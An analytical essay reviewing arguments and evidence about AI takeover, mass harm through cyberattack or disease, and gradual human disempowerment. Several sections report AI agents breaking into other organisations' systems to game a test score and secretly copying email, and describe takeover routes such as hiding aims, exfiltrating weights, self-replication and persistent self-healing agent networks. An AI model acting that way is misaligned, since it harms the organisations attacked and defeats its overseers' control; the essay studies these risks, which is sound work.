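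The AI's advantage seems to come from the volume of text it produced. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the change of opinion very well, and their accuracy made little difference. Participants mostly could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, which would help a deceptive AI.

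In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. But when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

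A shift of a few points on a policy question is very different from the devotion of Napoleon's soldiers. Giving away part of a £1 bonus costs almost nothing, whereas someone who knowingly sheltered a hostile AI could go to prison. The participants had also volunteered for paid conversations with strangers, which many of the people an AI would want to recruit would not do.

But the average effect may be the wrong thing to measure. An AI in contact with millions of people might need only a few hundred of them to do what it asked, and most of those wouldn't have to know what they were helping with. It could also talk to them every day, which might counteract the decay. Hackenburg and colleagues say that future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects. Until then, the study mainly shows that AIs already have a skill that, according to the critique, they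 might never acquire, but it doesn't show that they could build a following.

### Computers that nobody can switch off

Karnofsky concedes that people could make things harder for AIs that caused trouble by unplugging their servers. If the AIs' hostility became obvious while most of them ran in a few places, people could attack those places. So the AIs in his story mostly behave well until they have what he calls an "AI headquarters", property where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. Human allies might own the property, or the AIs might exploit security holes in a company's own servers and make it look as if they were still doing profitable work. Karnofsky doesn't think running only a few AIs would keep people safe, because one that escaped would find a lot of unused hardware and little competition for it.

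The UK government's AI Security Institute tests for some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks. The tasks cover obtaining resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control, getting the copy to run on other computers, and keeping it running there for a long time. Success rates on the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, according to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

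The six-in-ten success rate is for component tasks, which the AI Security Institute tested separately in a sealed environment, with simulated versions of outside services such as payment processors where possible. The institute does not claim that a model that passed them all could copy itself across the internet from start to finish. In the first round, five leading models did well on many components but had difficulty with the identity checks that some services require. On the real internet, a copy would also have to survive people looking for it. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that the institute thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions, and that it had no evidence that any had tried to replicate spontaneously.

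### The break-ins of 2026

In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke into another company's systems, ran code on dozens of its servers, gained full control of one and exposed some private data, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. OpenAI said the attack did not affect customer data or the availability of the service. The intrusion lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity on its own side until 19 July.

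At the end of July, the AI company Anthropic revealed that its models had breached three organizations (Mousicos 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). In September, OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first said (Kobie 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*). Nolan reports that outside researchers then found undisclosed attacks by OpenAI's agents on Australian government sites, a US data site and the University of New Mexico.

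How serious the Australian case seems depends on how it is described. IT Pro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* says that an OpenAI agent hacked a national healthcare database. Carlson (2026), in *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents*, refers to Medicare's statistics reporting service, which sounds much less alarming because such a service need not hold anyone's medical records. IT Pro also says that the two companies could be investigating tens of thousands of breaches. If investigators confirmed that figure, it would considerably change the assessment.

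In October India's cybersecurity agency announced that AI models under test had broken into the live systems of Indian organizations and read confidential records. None of the victims had noticed, and all of them learned of the break-ins from the AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), which reports that Anthropic disclosed at least four cases. These cases bear on the objection that people would detect a takeover early, because detection depended entirely on developers examining their own models' behaviour, and an AI that had escaped its developer would not be monitored that way.

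These incidents are still far from a takeover. None of the accounts describes an AI that kept access to someone else's systems, built up funds or enlisted people. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test, and METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Hindustan Times quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure. If he is right, this is the closest incident yet to Karnofsky's scenario of AIs occupying their developer's servers, although OpenAI evidently got its machines back.

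Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even if this forecast came true, the agents would not necessarily rule anything, because damaging a system is much easier than running it for one's own purposes. One commenter on MIRI's request pointed out that the Stuxnet worm is said to have ruined a fifth of Iran's nuclear centrifuges, but that this gave nobody useful control of the Iranian nuclear programme.

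By November some people were wrongly blaming rogue AI for technical failures. After failures at Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase, the US homeland security secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible, though he also said he was 98% certain that the failures were not cyberattacks. Investigations pointed to causes such as a router installation and a software bug, and IBTimes UK found no reports of evidence of malicious activity. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed a genuine but minor case of rogue AI, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but had never run them.

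### From hiding to open conflict

*Superintelligence 8* summarizes Bostrom's stages of an AI takeover. Researchers build a "seed" AI that becomes increasingly good at improving itself. It then becomes the main force behind its own improvement and develops whatever important skills it still lacks. Next it prepares in secret by working out a long-term plan, pretending to be nice and, if necessary, escaping from human control. Finally it acts openly, perhaps killing people at the start to remove opposition. Bostrom thinks such an AI would benefit from "superpowers" in strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, moneymaking and raising its own intelligence. A skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization.

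An AI that met this extremely high standard in all six areas would presumably win. The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions whether greater intelligence brings correspondingly greater power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and humanity to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks whether an elephant and a mouse might be a better comparison. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but do not control what mice do.

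Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares turned the stages into a story in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI called Sable conceals its aims from the company that made it, copies itself outside the company's control, acquires money and computing power, and works through people, most of whom don't know what they are working for. It later causes a pandemic that leaves the survivors dependent on AI labour, and eventually it no longer needs them. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one illustration of how a takeover might go, and they expect a real superintelligence to use methods they cannot foresee.

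One commenter on MIRI's 2014 request answered with a parody of such stories, set in 1920, in which an AI does arithmetic over the telephone, takes over the calculations of every big company and so conquers the world. The commenter complained that anyone can take a future technology, imagine an AI that has it early, and call the result world domination. Calculating machines actually spread to everybody during the twentieth century.

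The forum critique makes the more practical objection that the final stage would require new weapons, which need specialized factories, particular materials, experimental data and repeated testing. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, and the aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. An AI would probably be quicker, but it would have to work in secret or defend the site during construction.

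This is a serious difficulty for plans that rely on unheard-of technology, but less so for Karnofsky, who lists several ways his AIs could complete a takeover. They could build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, infiltrate computer systems until they could disable or control most other people's equipment, use extremely powerful weapons such as pathogens, or combine these methods. Only the first clearly requires an arsenal of machines, but all of them are forms of attack. Karnofsky's argument is therefore good evidence that an AI would not need weapons at the start, but it provides no evidence that the AI could avoid using force in the end.

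He expects some warning signs before an attack but doubts they would save anyone, since civil wars and revolutions also have warning signs and people still go from peace to fighting very quickly. A commenter thought the comparison too pessimistic because many interests compete in a civil war, whereas an AI takeover would be bad for nearly everyone, so people would have a strong incentive to unite against it. The commenter admitted that humanity's record on global problems was not flawless.

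### Whether an AI would try

Karnofsky left for later the question of why AIs would seek power. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading attempts to supply a motive fail. Even if power would help an agent achieve almost any goal, it doesn't follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone enough of it that humanity permanently loses control. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned, but it would be very unlikely to overthrow humanity to get more of it.

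The best-known formal argument comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 defined the power of a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

Here V(s) is the value of the best plan available from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over the rewards the agent might have. The number γ, which is less than 1, determines how much future rewards count. So power means being in a good position to get what one wants later, whatever that is.

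Turner and colleagues then proved that situations with more options usually give more power. In one of their examples, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms, each with several places to go. If it values being shut down at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut down. But if one shuffles the same values among the possible outcomes, the 3 will usually land in one of the rooms, because the rooms contain more places. The agent will therefore stay switched on under most ways of assigning the values.

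Thorstad replies that an agent acts on the values it has, and that training doesn't shuffle values at random. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could rob, blackmail or murder her, but having many such options doesn't make him any less likely to help her across. Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large "Dreamland" of harmless states in which the agent can only count sheep. By the logic of the theorem, most agents would then choose Dreamland and stay there. So either the danger is very easy to remove, or counting options is a poor guide to what agents will do.

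This criticism of the theorem seems convincing, but it does not show that advanced AIs will be safe, and Thorstad's positive evidence is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living human a tumour to cure cancer faster, and it refused, giving sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what an agent does during a long and difficult task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face could probably have explained why one shouldn't break into other people's computers. However, they seem to have done it to get a test score, which is the sort of limited misbehaviour that Thorstad expects. Someone who fears a takeover has to believe that such overreach will grow with the systems' abilities, and the incidents of 2026 are too few and too recent to show whether it does.

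## Mass harm through cyberattack or disease

Thorstad's doubts about why an AI would seek power matter less when a person supplies the motive. A group that wants to kill a great many people, or a government that wants to frighten its enemies, could use a capable AI that doesn't seek power. A misaligned AI could do the same damage deliberately or as a by-product of another task. Mass death is an easier goal than the takeover Karnofsky describes because the attacker doesn't have to hold territory or govern anyone afterwards, and either cyberattack or disease might achieve it without autonomous weapons.

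### How one failure leads to others

A cyberattack seldom kills anyone directly, but it can stop machines that people depend on, and those machines depend on one another. Waterworks need electricity for their pumps. Card payments need electricity, a data connection and a working computer at the bank. Hospitals have emergency generators, but these burn diesel, which arrives by lorry from depots that need electricity to pump it. A hospital that loses its water supply soon has trouble with cleaning and dialysis, even if it still has power. Power companies need telephones to direct repair crews and fuel to move them, so a long blackout makes repairs harder. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that experts have warned a major attack on the US grid could disrupt water, communications and transport.

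The death toll would depend mostly on how long the services stayed off. A six-hour blackout would inconvenience most people and endanger anyone on a ventilator at home. After several weeks, people would die from dirty water, cold or heat, lack of medicine and eventually hunger. An attacker who wanted mass death would therefore have to disable many systems at once and stop engineers from restoring them. The second task is probably harder, because engineers can disconnect a computer and turn a valve by hand. Physical damage to large equipment takes much longer to repair than corrupted software.

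AI can also contribute to failures without attacking anything. As models find software flaws faster, administrators have to install patches faster, and some patches cause problems. US officials have linked hurried updates to several of the November outages that some people wrongly blamed on rogue AI, according to Adevărul's *„Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești”*, a Romanian article that draws on a Financial Times analysis.

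### Military cyber agents

In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Timothy Dubber and Seth Lazar warn about MAICAs, AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations entirely by themselves. They wrote the paper because they thought AI safety researchers and military ethicists had both missed this danger. AI safety researchers described loss of control vaguely and mostly in connection with superintelligence, while military ethicists concentrated on armed robots. Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue robot to an industrial accident, because a robot that escapes its operators soon runs out of fuel and ammunition. A MAICA does not depend on such supplies.

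Dubber and Lazar divided a cyberattack into seven stages, from gathering information about the target to achieving the attacker's purpose. In 2025, specialised AI tools could already perform every stage except the last with little or no human help. The missing part was software reliable enough to direct all the tools towards a goal on messy, real networks. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a complete military AI cyber agent (MAICA). They regarded the gap as an engineering problem, far easier than building a superintelligence, and concluded that MAICAs would almost certainly arrive before superintelligence.

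States have two reasons to build military AI agents that can cause mass harm. They could coerce an enemy by threatening its electricity, fuel and water, so a military agent would probably specialise in attacking these services. A government might also want a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys its leadership, which could appeal to small countries that can't afford nuclear weapons. Both reasons encourage states to deploy agents before testing them properly.

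Three features of computer networks would then make a runaway agent hard to stop:

- Replication: the agent copies itself to other machines, so seizing one machine does not stop it.
- Distribution: the agent runs different parts of one system on machines in different places, so it doesn't depend on any single location.
- Data redundancy: several machines store the same data, so others can take over when some go offline.

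Together these would produce a network that repairs itself. Defenders would have to find every fragment among billions of vulnerable devices, and they might never be certain that they had. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread over distant machines would be slow and have trouble staying synchronised. They expect engineers to solve these problems within a few years, particularly if a rich state pays for the work.

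Dubber and Lazar also answer three objections. The first is that autonomous agents are too fragile to work unsupervised. They reply that network traffic follows published rules and is much easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield. WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs that could not adapt, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017. The second objection is that defenders would notice such large models moving around. But thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without anyone noticing in time, and an agent could install its full model on just a few powerful machines. The third is that states could ban MAICAs. Dubber and Lazar think a ban would fail because cyberweapons are cheap and deniable, and because showing inspectors a method of attack makes it useless.

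These replies make a persistent rogue agent believable, but they do less to show that one could cause mass death. Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe by its enormous losses and place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which killed more than 200,000 people, at the lower end of the scale. They do not estimate how long an agent could keep the power or water off, or how many people would die. WannaCry and NotPetya were extremely expensive, but they caused nowhere near as many deaths as the tsunami. Attacking also conflicts somewhat with hiding, because an agent that blacks out a region switches off the computers it occupies there, and each attack gives defenders a reason to look for it.

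Their own recommendations show where the argument is weakest. They want utilities to separate their networks, keep manual controls and maintain paper records and other backups that need no computer. An agent that nobody can remove from the network would be a very costly nuisance to a utility with these fallbacks, but could be deadly if the utility lacks them. They say existing infrastructure often does, mainly because of the cost.

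### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested whether a single model can direct a whole attack. It builds "cyber ranges", simulated networks for models to break into. One, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from a first survey to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates a human would need about 20 hours. The model begins with access to the network and may use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026).

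| Model | Attempts that completed The Last Ones | Attempts that completed Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. That version got stuck in the ordinary office part of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the later successes. Each model had only ten attempts, so the difference between three successes and six could partly be luck. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes that GPT-5.5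 had succeeded only twice in AISI's first report.

Neither range had anyone defending it, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore spent five months designing, building and securing a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted route for an attacker. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, which may refer to a single fast run.

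The result has important limitations. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, switched off one of the network's protections for technical reasons, and given the models a better starting position than it intended. Automated security software was running, but no person or AI responded to the attack. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cybersecurity agency, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. He thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

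OpenAI had already reached a similar view of Astra. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, the company said it could not rule out a "Critical" level of ability under its Preparedness Framework, its own rules for dangerous capabilities. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first model at that level. A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

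OpenAI's evidence included expert-led tests in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, an outside tester, also gave the model challenges that used real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the "Elite" ones.

Both conditions for the "Critical" designation concern skill at breaking into systems, and neither requires that the model could cause a particular number of deaths. OpenAI released Astra two days after the designation, with added protections, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). When testers tried to trick Astra into giving forbidden cyber help, it refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past Astra's refusals, though OpenAI has further protections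 behind them.

Such safeguards do nothing about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that these models trail the leading closed ones by about seven months on The Last Ones, and that a full-length run with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. Haigh put the general lag at four to six months and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. If he is right, the companies' restrictions give utilities perhaps a year to improve their defences.

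The tests fill much of the gap that Dubber and Lazar identified in 2025, since Astra directed complete attacks by itself for many hours. They didn't cover the self-healing network, and most of the targets were office computers.

### What past attacks suggest

Attackers have been breaking into infrastructure for years, usually without much skill. Hammer reviews the records of US agencies in *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller that still had its factory password at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. The operators disconnected it and ran the station by hand. The same campaign compromised at least 75 controllers in the United States, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems. In January 2024, attackers guessed a password in Muleshoe, Texas, and made a water tank overflow for about half an hour. Yet Hammer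 finds no case in which a cyberattack blacked out the US grid, seized control of a gas pipeline or sent contaminated water to a tap. Hackers did cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in 2015, but engineers restored it within hours, largely by working the switches manually.

Breaking in may be much easier than causing a disaster. In a 2020 ransomware attack on a gas operator, according to Hammer, the attackers locked the screens that staff used to watch the pipeline but never touched the controllers. However, some of the most capable attackers may have held back on purpose. US agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had been inside American infrastructure networks for at least five years, preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The peacetime record is therefore weak evidence of what such a group could do in a war, and even weaker evidence of what an attacker who doesn't fear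 retaliation could do.

So far AI has mostly made human attackers faster. Orange Cyberdefense, a security company, counted about 7,500 cyber extortion cases in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025, Adevărul reports. None of the incidents it analysed was a fully automated AI attack. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* describes tests by Frenos, a cybersecurity firm, in which the best commercial models produced workable plans against water and power systems about nine times in ten. The models worked from information Frenos supplied and sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they didn't have. When real attackers used Claude against a Mexican water utility in January, they found the monitoring screens but failed to reach the operational controls.

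*The Day After 2* (Lawson, 2026) responds to reports that AI companies expected a major cyberattack within 6 to 12 months, probably on finance, the internet or even power and water. Lawson thinks this alarm repeats a story that American officials have told about cybersecurity for thirty years, in which catastrophe is inevitable and Washington will act only afterward. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of AI agents taking over the internet "far-fetched", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens*.

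Thirty years of failed predictions are a good reason to distrust the next one, especially if it gives a date. They are a weaker reason to think that the disaster cannot happen, because they were about a time when a complicated attack needed a team of rare experts. The evidence for costly disruption with some deaths is much stronger than the evidence for mass death. To cause mass death, an attacker would have to keep essential services off across a large area for weeks while people tried to restore them, which nobody has done yet.

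### Three barriers to a biological attack

Unlike a blackout, a pandemic spreads from person to person, so an attacker needs to succeed only once, and disconnecting a computer cannot end the outbreak. But a pandemic is much harder to start. An attacker has to identify or design a suitable pathogen, produce it, and release it in a way that begins an outbreak. Design largely requires knowledge, while production also requires equipment, materials and manual skills that people mostly learn through practice. Release requires different expertise again, and a group can hardly rehearse it without being caught.

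If each barrier is passable only after the one before it, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

P = d × m × r

where d is the chance of obtaining a workable design, m the chance of making the pathogen given the design, and r the chance of releasing it effectively once it exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that d = 0.5, m = 0.1 and r = 0.2. Then P is 1%. An AI that made the design certain would only double this to 2%. An AI that raised each factor by half would raise P to about 3.4%. Moderate help with everything can therefore be worse than perfect help with design, and a model's knowledge of biology is a poor measure of the danger by itself. The formula also covers only one attempt. If AI persuaded ten times as many groups that an attack was worth trying, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold even if P stayed the same.

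### A trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helps with the practical part. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned each person to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models didn't have the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that together represent the laboratory work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

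The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times what it was without AI.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect, but it cannot exclude a moderate one.

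Other results slightly favored the AI group. It did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. That difference fell just short of statistical significance, but it was larger, and significant, among people who attended nearly all the sessions. When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. In an analysis added after seeing the results, they pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

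The participants' experience helps explain why the effect was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model. Many laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching someone than by reading instructions. During the study, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models also often gave wrong answers on a task analysing genetic sequences, and a novice may not recognise a wrong answer.

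A real attempt would be harder than the trial because it would also require obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory, and combining the steps into one continuous project. But the models date from mid-2025, and participants got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 only in the seventh week. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. The trial also included no trained biologists, who might gain more from AI than novices do because they can spot mistakes and ask better questions.

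Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology gave a different account in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, announcing that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The two accounts may be compatible, since AI could make an individual procedure accessible without enabling a novice to complete a long sequence of them. Hong and colleagues' finding about cell growth fits this reading. But success at one procedure isn't evidence that a lone amateur could cause a pandemic, nor does a trial of mid-2025 chatbots provide evidence that later systems couldn't help one do so.

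### Whether a pathogen counts

A pathogen released to kill people is a weapon, but not an autonomous one, because it doesn't select its targets. A pandemic that someone deliberately started with AI's help would therefore show that an AGI transition can go badly without autonomous weapons, but not that it can go badly without weapons of any kind. A laboratory accident would show both. If researchers used AI to speed up legitimate work on dangerous viruses and one escaped, millions could die although nobody had made or used a weapon.

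Cyberattack is a less clear case. Dubber and Lazar's agents are not physical weapons, but no person decides whom they attack, which is also what worries critics of armed drones. A ban on armed drones would not affect these agents, so it makes sense to keep the two apart when deciding whether such a ban would prevent catastrophe.

### Mass death and extinction

Neither a cyberattack nor a disease would easily cause extinction. A disease that killed 99% of the roughly eight billion people alive would still leave about 80 million survivors, nearly the population of Germany. Killing the rest would get progressively harder, because frightened people avoid one another, remote islands turn ships away, and some people are immune or lucky. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would need several pathogens or some other way to reach the survivors.

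A cyberattack is even less suited to the purpose, because it harms people in proportion to their dependence on networks. The collapse of supplies could kill a large part of the population of a city of ten million, but it would have much less effect on a village with a well and its own crops.

How much these routes matter depends on whether bad outcomes include mass death or only extinction. If mass death counts, one severe pandemic or a blackout lasting months would be enough to show that autonomous weapons are unnecessary. The same examples are incomplete as a case for extinction, because they leave open what would kill the last few million people.

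## Losing control without an attack

Humanity could lose the ability to steer its own future, an outcome called disempowerment, without anyone being killed. This might happen through ordinary business and politics, and perhaps without any power-seeking AI. In one version, Sotala's gradual takeover, people voluntarily hand functions over to AI systems. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is an influential early account of disempowerment.

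Christiano, an AI safety researcher, notes that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. A campaign can try many ways of persuading Bob to vote for Alice and keep whichever works, but it can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants. Similarly, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Christiano expects AI to make people much better at reaching measurable goals while progress on other goals lags.

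A city might tell an AI-run police force to reduce complaints. The force might start by catching burglars, then find that hiding its failures and discouraging victims from complaining works just as well. People notice and choose a better measure, and Christiano thinks such repairs will succeed for a while. But each repair makes the system more complicated, until people need AI to make the repairs too, and they judge that AI by something easy to measure. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals collectively oppose any large attempt at reform. Investors still own companies on paper, but their advisers only give them the impression of having an effect. People may never all agree at any one moment that things have gone wrong, partly because they really will get richer for a time.

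Christiano tells a second story, which probably ends in obvious destruction, in which training produces systems that seek influence and behave well only while it benefits them. The first story involves no hostile AI or violence, but it depends on people repeatedly failing to find measures that track what they care about. Christiano supports this by comparing it to corporate lobbying and corrupt officials, familiar problems that societies have usually survived.

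### Why institutions serve people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason this time might be different. They argue that states, companies and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers, so it has to pay wages and sell things that people want. A state needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so mistreating them harms the state. A culture needs people to pass it on, so one that ruined its members would tend to disappear with them.

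AI that does the work better and more cheaply removes these needs one at a time, and nobody has to intend the result. A firm that keeps its human staff loses customers to one that doesn't, and a ministry that insists on human caseworkers looks slow and wasteful. The losses reinforce each other. Companies with few employees have less reason to support policies that help workers, and governments that depend on those companies for revenue have more reason to listen to them. AI-made news and entertainment can make the new arrangement seem normal, while people who have lost their income and standing find it harder to argue against it.

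*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes the political end point as a state that AI runs effectively but without working democratic participation. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI did what its developer intended, since each developer might intend only to win customers.

### A state that lives on AI taxes

A government might collect $100 billion a year, $80 billion of it from taxes on wages and workers' spending. If half the workforce went on strike for a month, the treasury would lose about $3.3 billion (80 × 1/2 × 1/12), and trains and ministries would stop running. If AI did most of the work, workers might supply $5 billion of the same revenue and AI companies $95 billion. The same strike would then cost the treasury about $0.2 billion, and hardly anything would stop. But if a company that pays $40 billion threatened to move its data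 centres abroad, the government could lose two-fifths of its income.

When a government depends on taxing workers, a good school partly pays for itself, because its pupils later earn more and pay more tax. If the government's revenue comes from AI instead, the school is only an expense, and a power station for data centres brings in more money. Citizens who live on state payments then have a strong reason to avoid annoying the government, which has lost much of its financial reason to keep them happy.

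*Position* (2026) argues that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. It compares a highly automated state to rentier states, which live on oil. The comparison is useful, but the paper overstates it by saying that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman spend heavily on their citizens, though they give them little political say. Norway also has a great deal of oil money, but it was a democracy before it found the oil and still is. Income that doesn't depend on citizens may therefore do most harm where institutions are already weak. But even oil states need people to staff their ministries and armies, and a highly automated state might not.

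*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* doubts that the link between taxation and representation matters much. It argues that ordinary people have influence because they can strike, rebel, vote or not turn up to work if the government ignores them. This seems right. Pensioners pay little tax on wages and cannot strike, but many democracies treat them well because they vote. In the imaginary country, citizens keep the vote, but whether it still protects them depends on whether they can find out what is going on and whether the ministries obey elected politicians.

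### Ownership, votes and honest advisers

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the economic part of the case fails as stated. If AIs earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AIs do earn wages, copying them is so easy that competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them. If they still became rich, governments could tax their income at more than 50%. A few people might end up with nearly everything, which is different from everyone losing power.

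He similarly argues that although AIs may produce most culture, people with money will choose what to consume. He expects those who fall for harmful material to visibly do badly, and others to copy the people who are flourishing. He also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would lose power if their AIs told them the truth, since they would know what was coming and have every reason to agree to stop it. He guesses that universal disempowerment despite solved technical alignment is a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

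A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* had the same difficulty, and asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the economy built gold statues to AI gods. They asked for a simple story in which each step was plausible and power ended up with AIs rather than with shareholders or dictators.

One weakness in Davidson's reply is that legal ownership can outlast control. British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but he has no say in how the government spends them. Ownership also depends on courts and police, which AI might increasingly run. One of the paper's authors expected the optimistic assumptions to fail first over AI rights, because AIs that could own property would no longer have to pass their income on to people.

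But competition does not obviously push in that direction. Davidson points out that an investor can let an AI make money with no supervision and still own the proceeds. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of human-owned company for AI agents, adds that human owners would not willingly let an AI spend the company's assets however it likes. For other forms of disempowerment, it recommends political remedies, which require a political system that still works.

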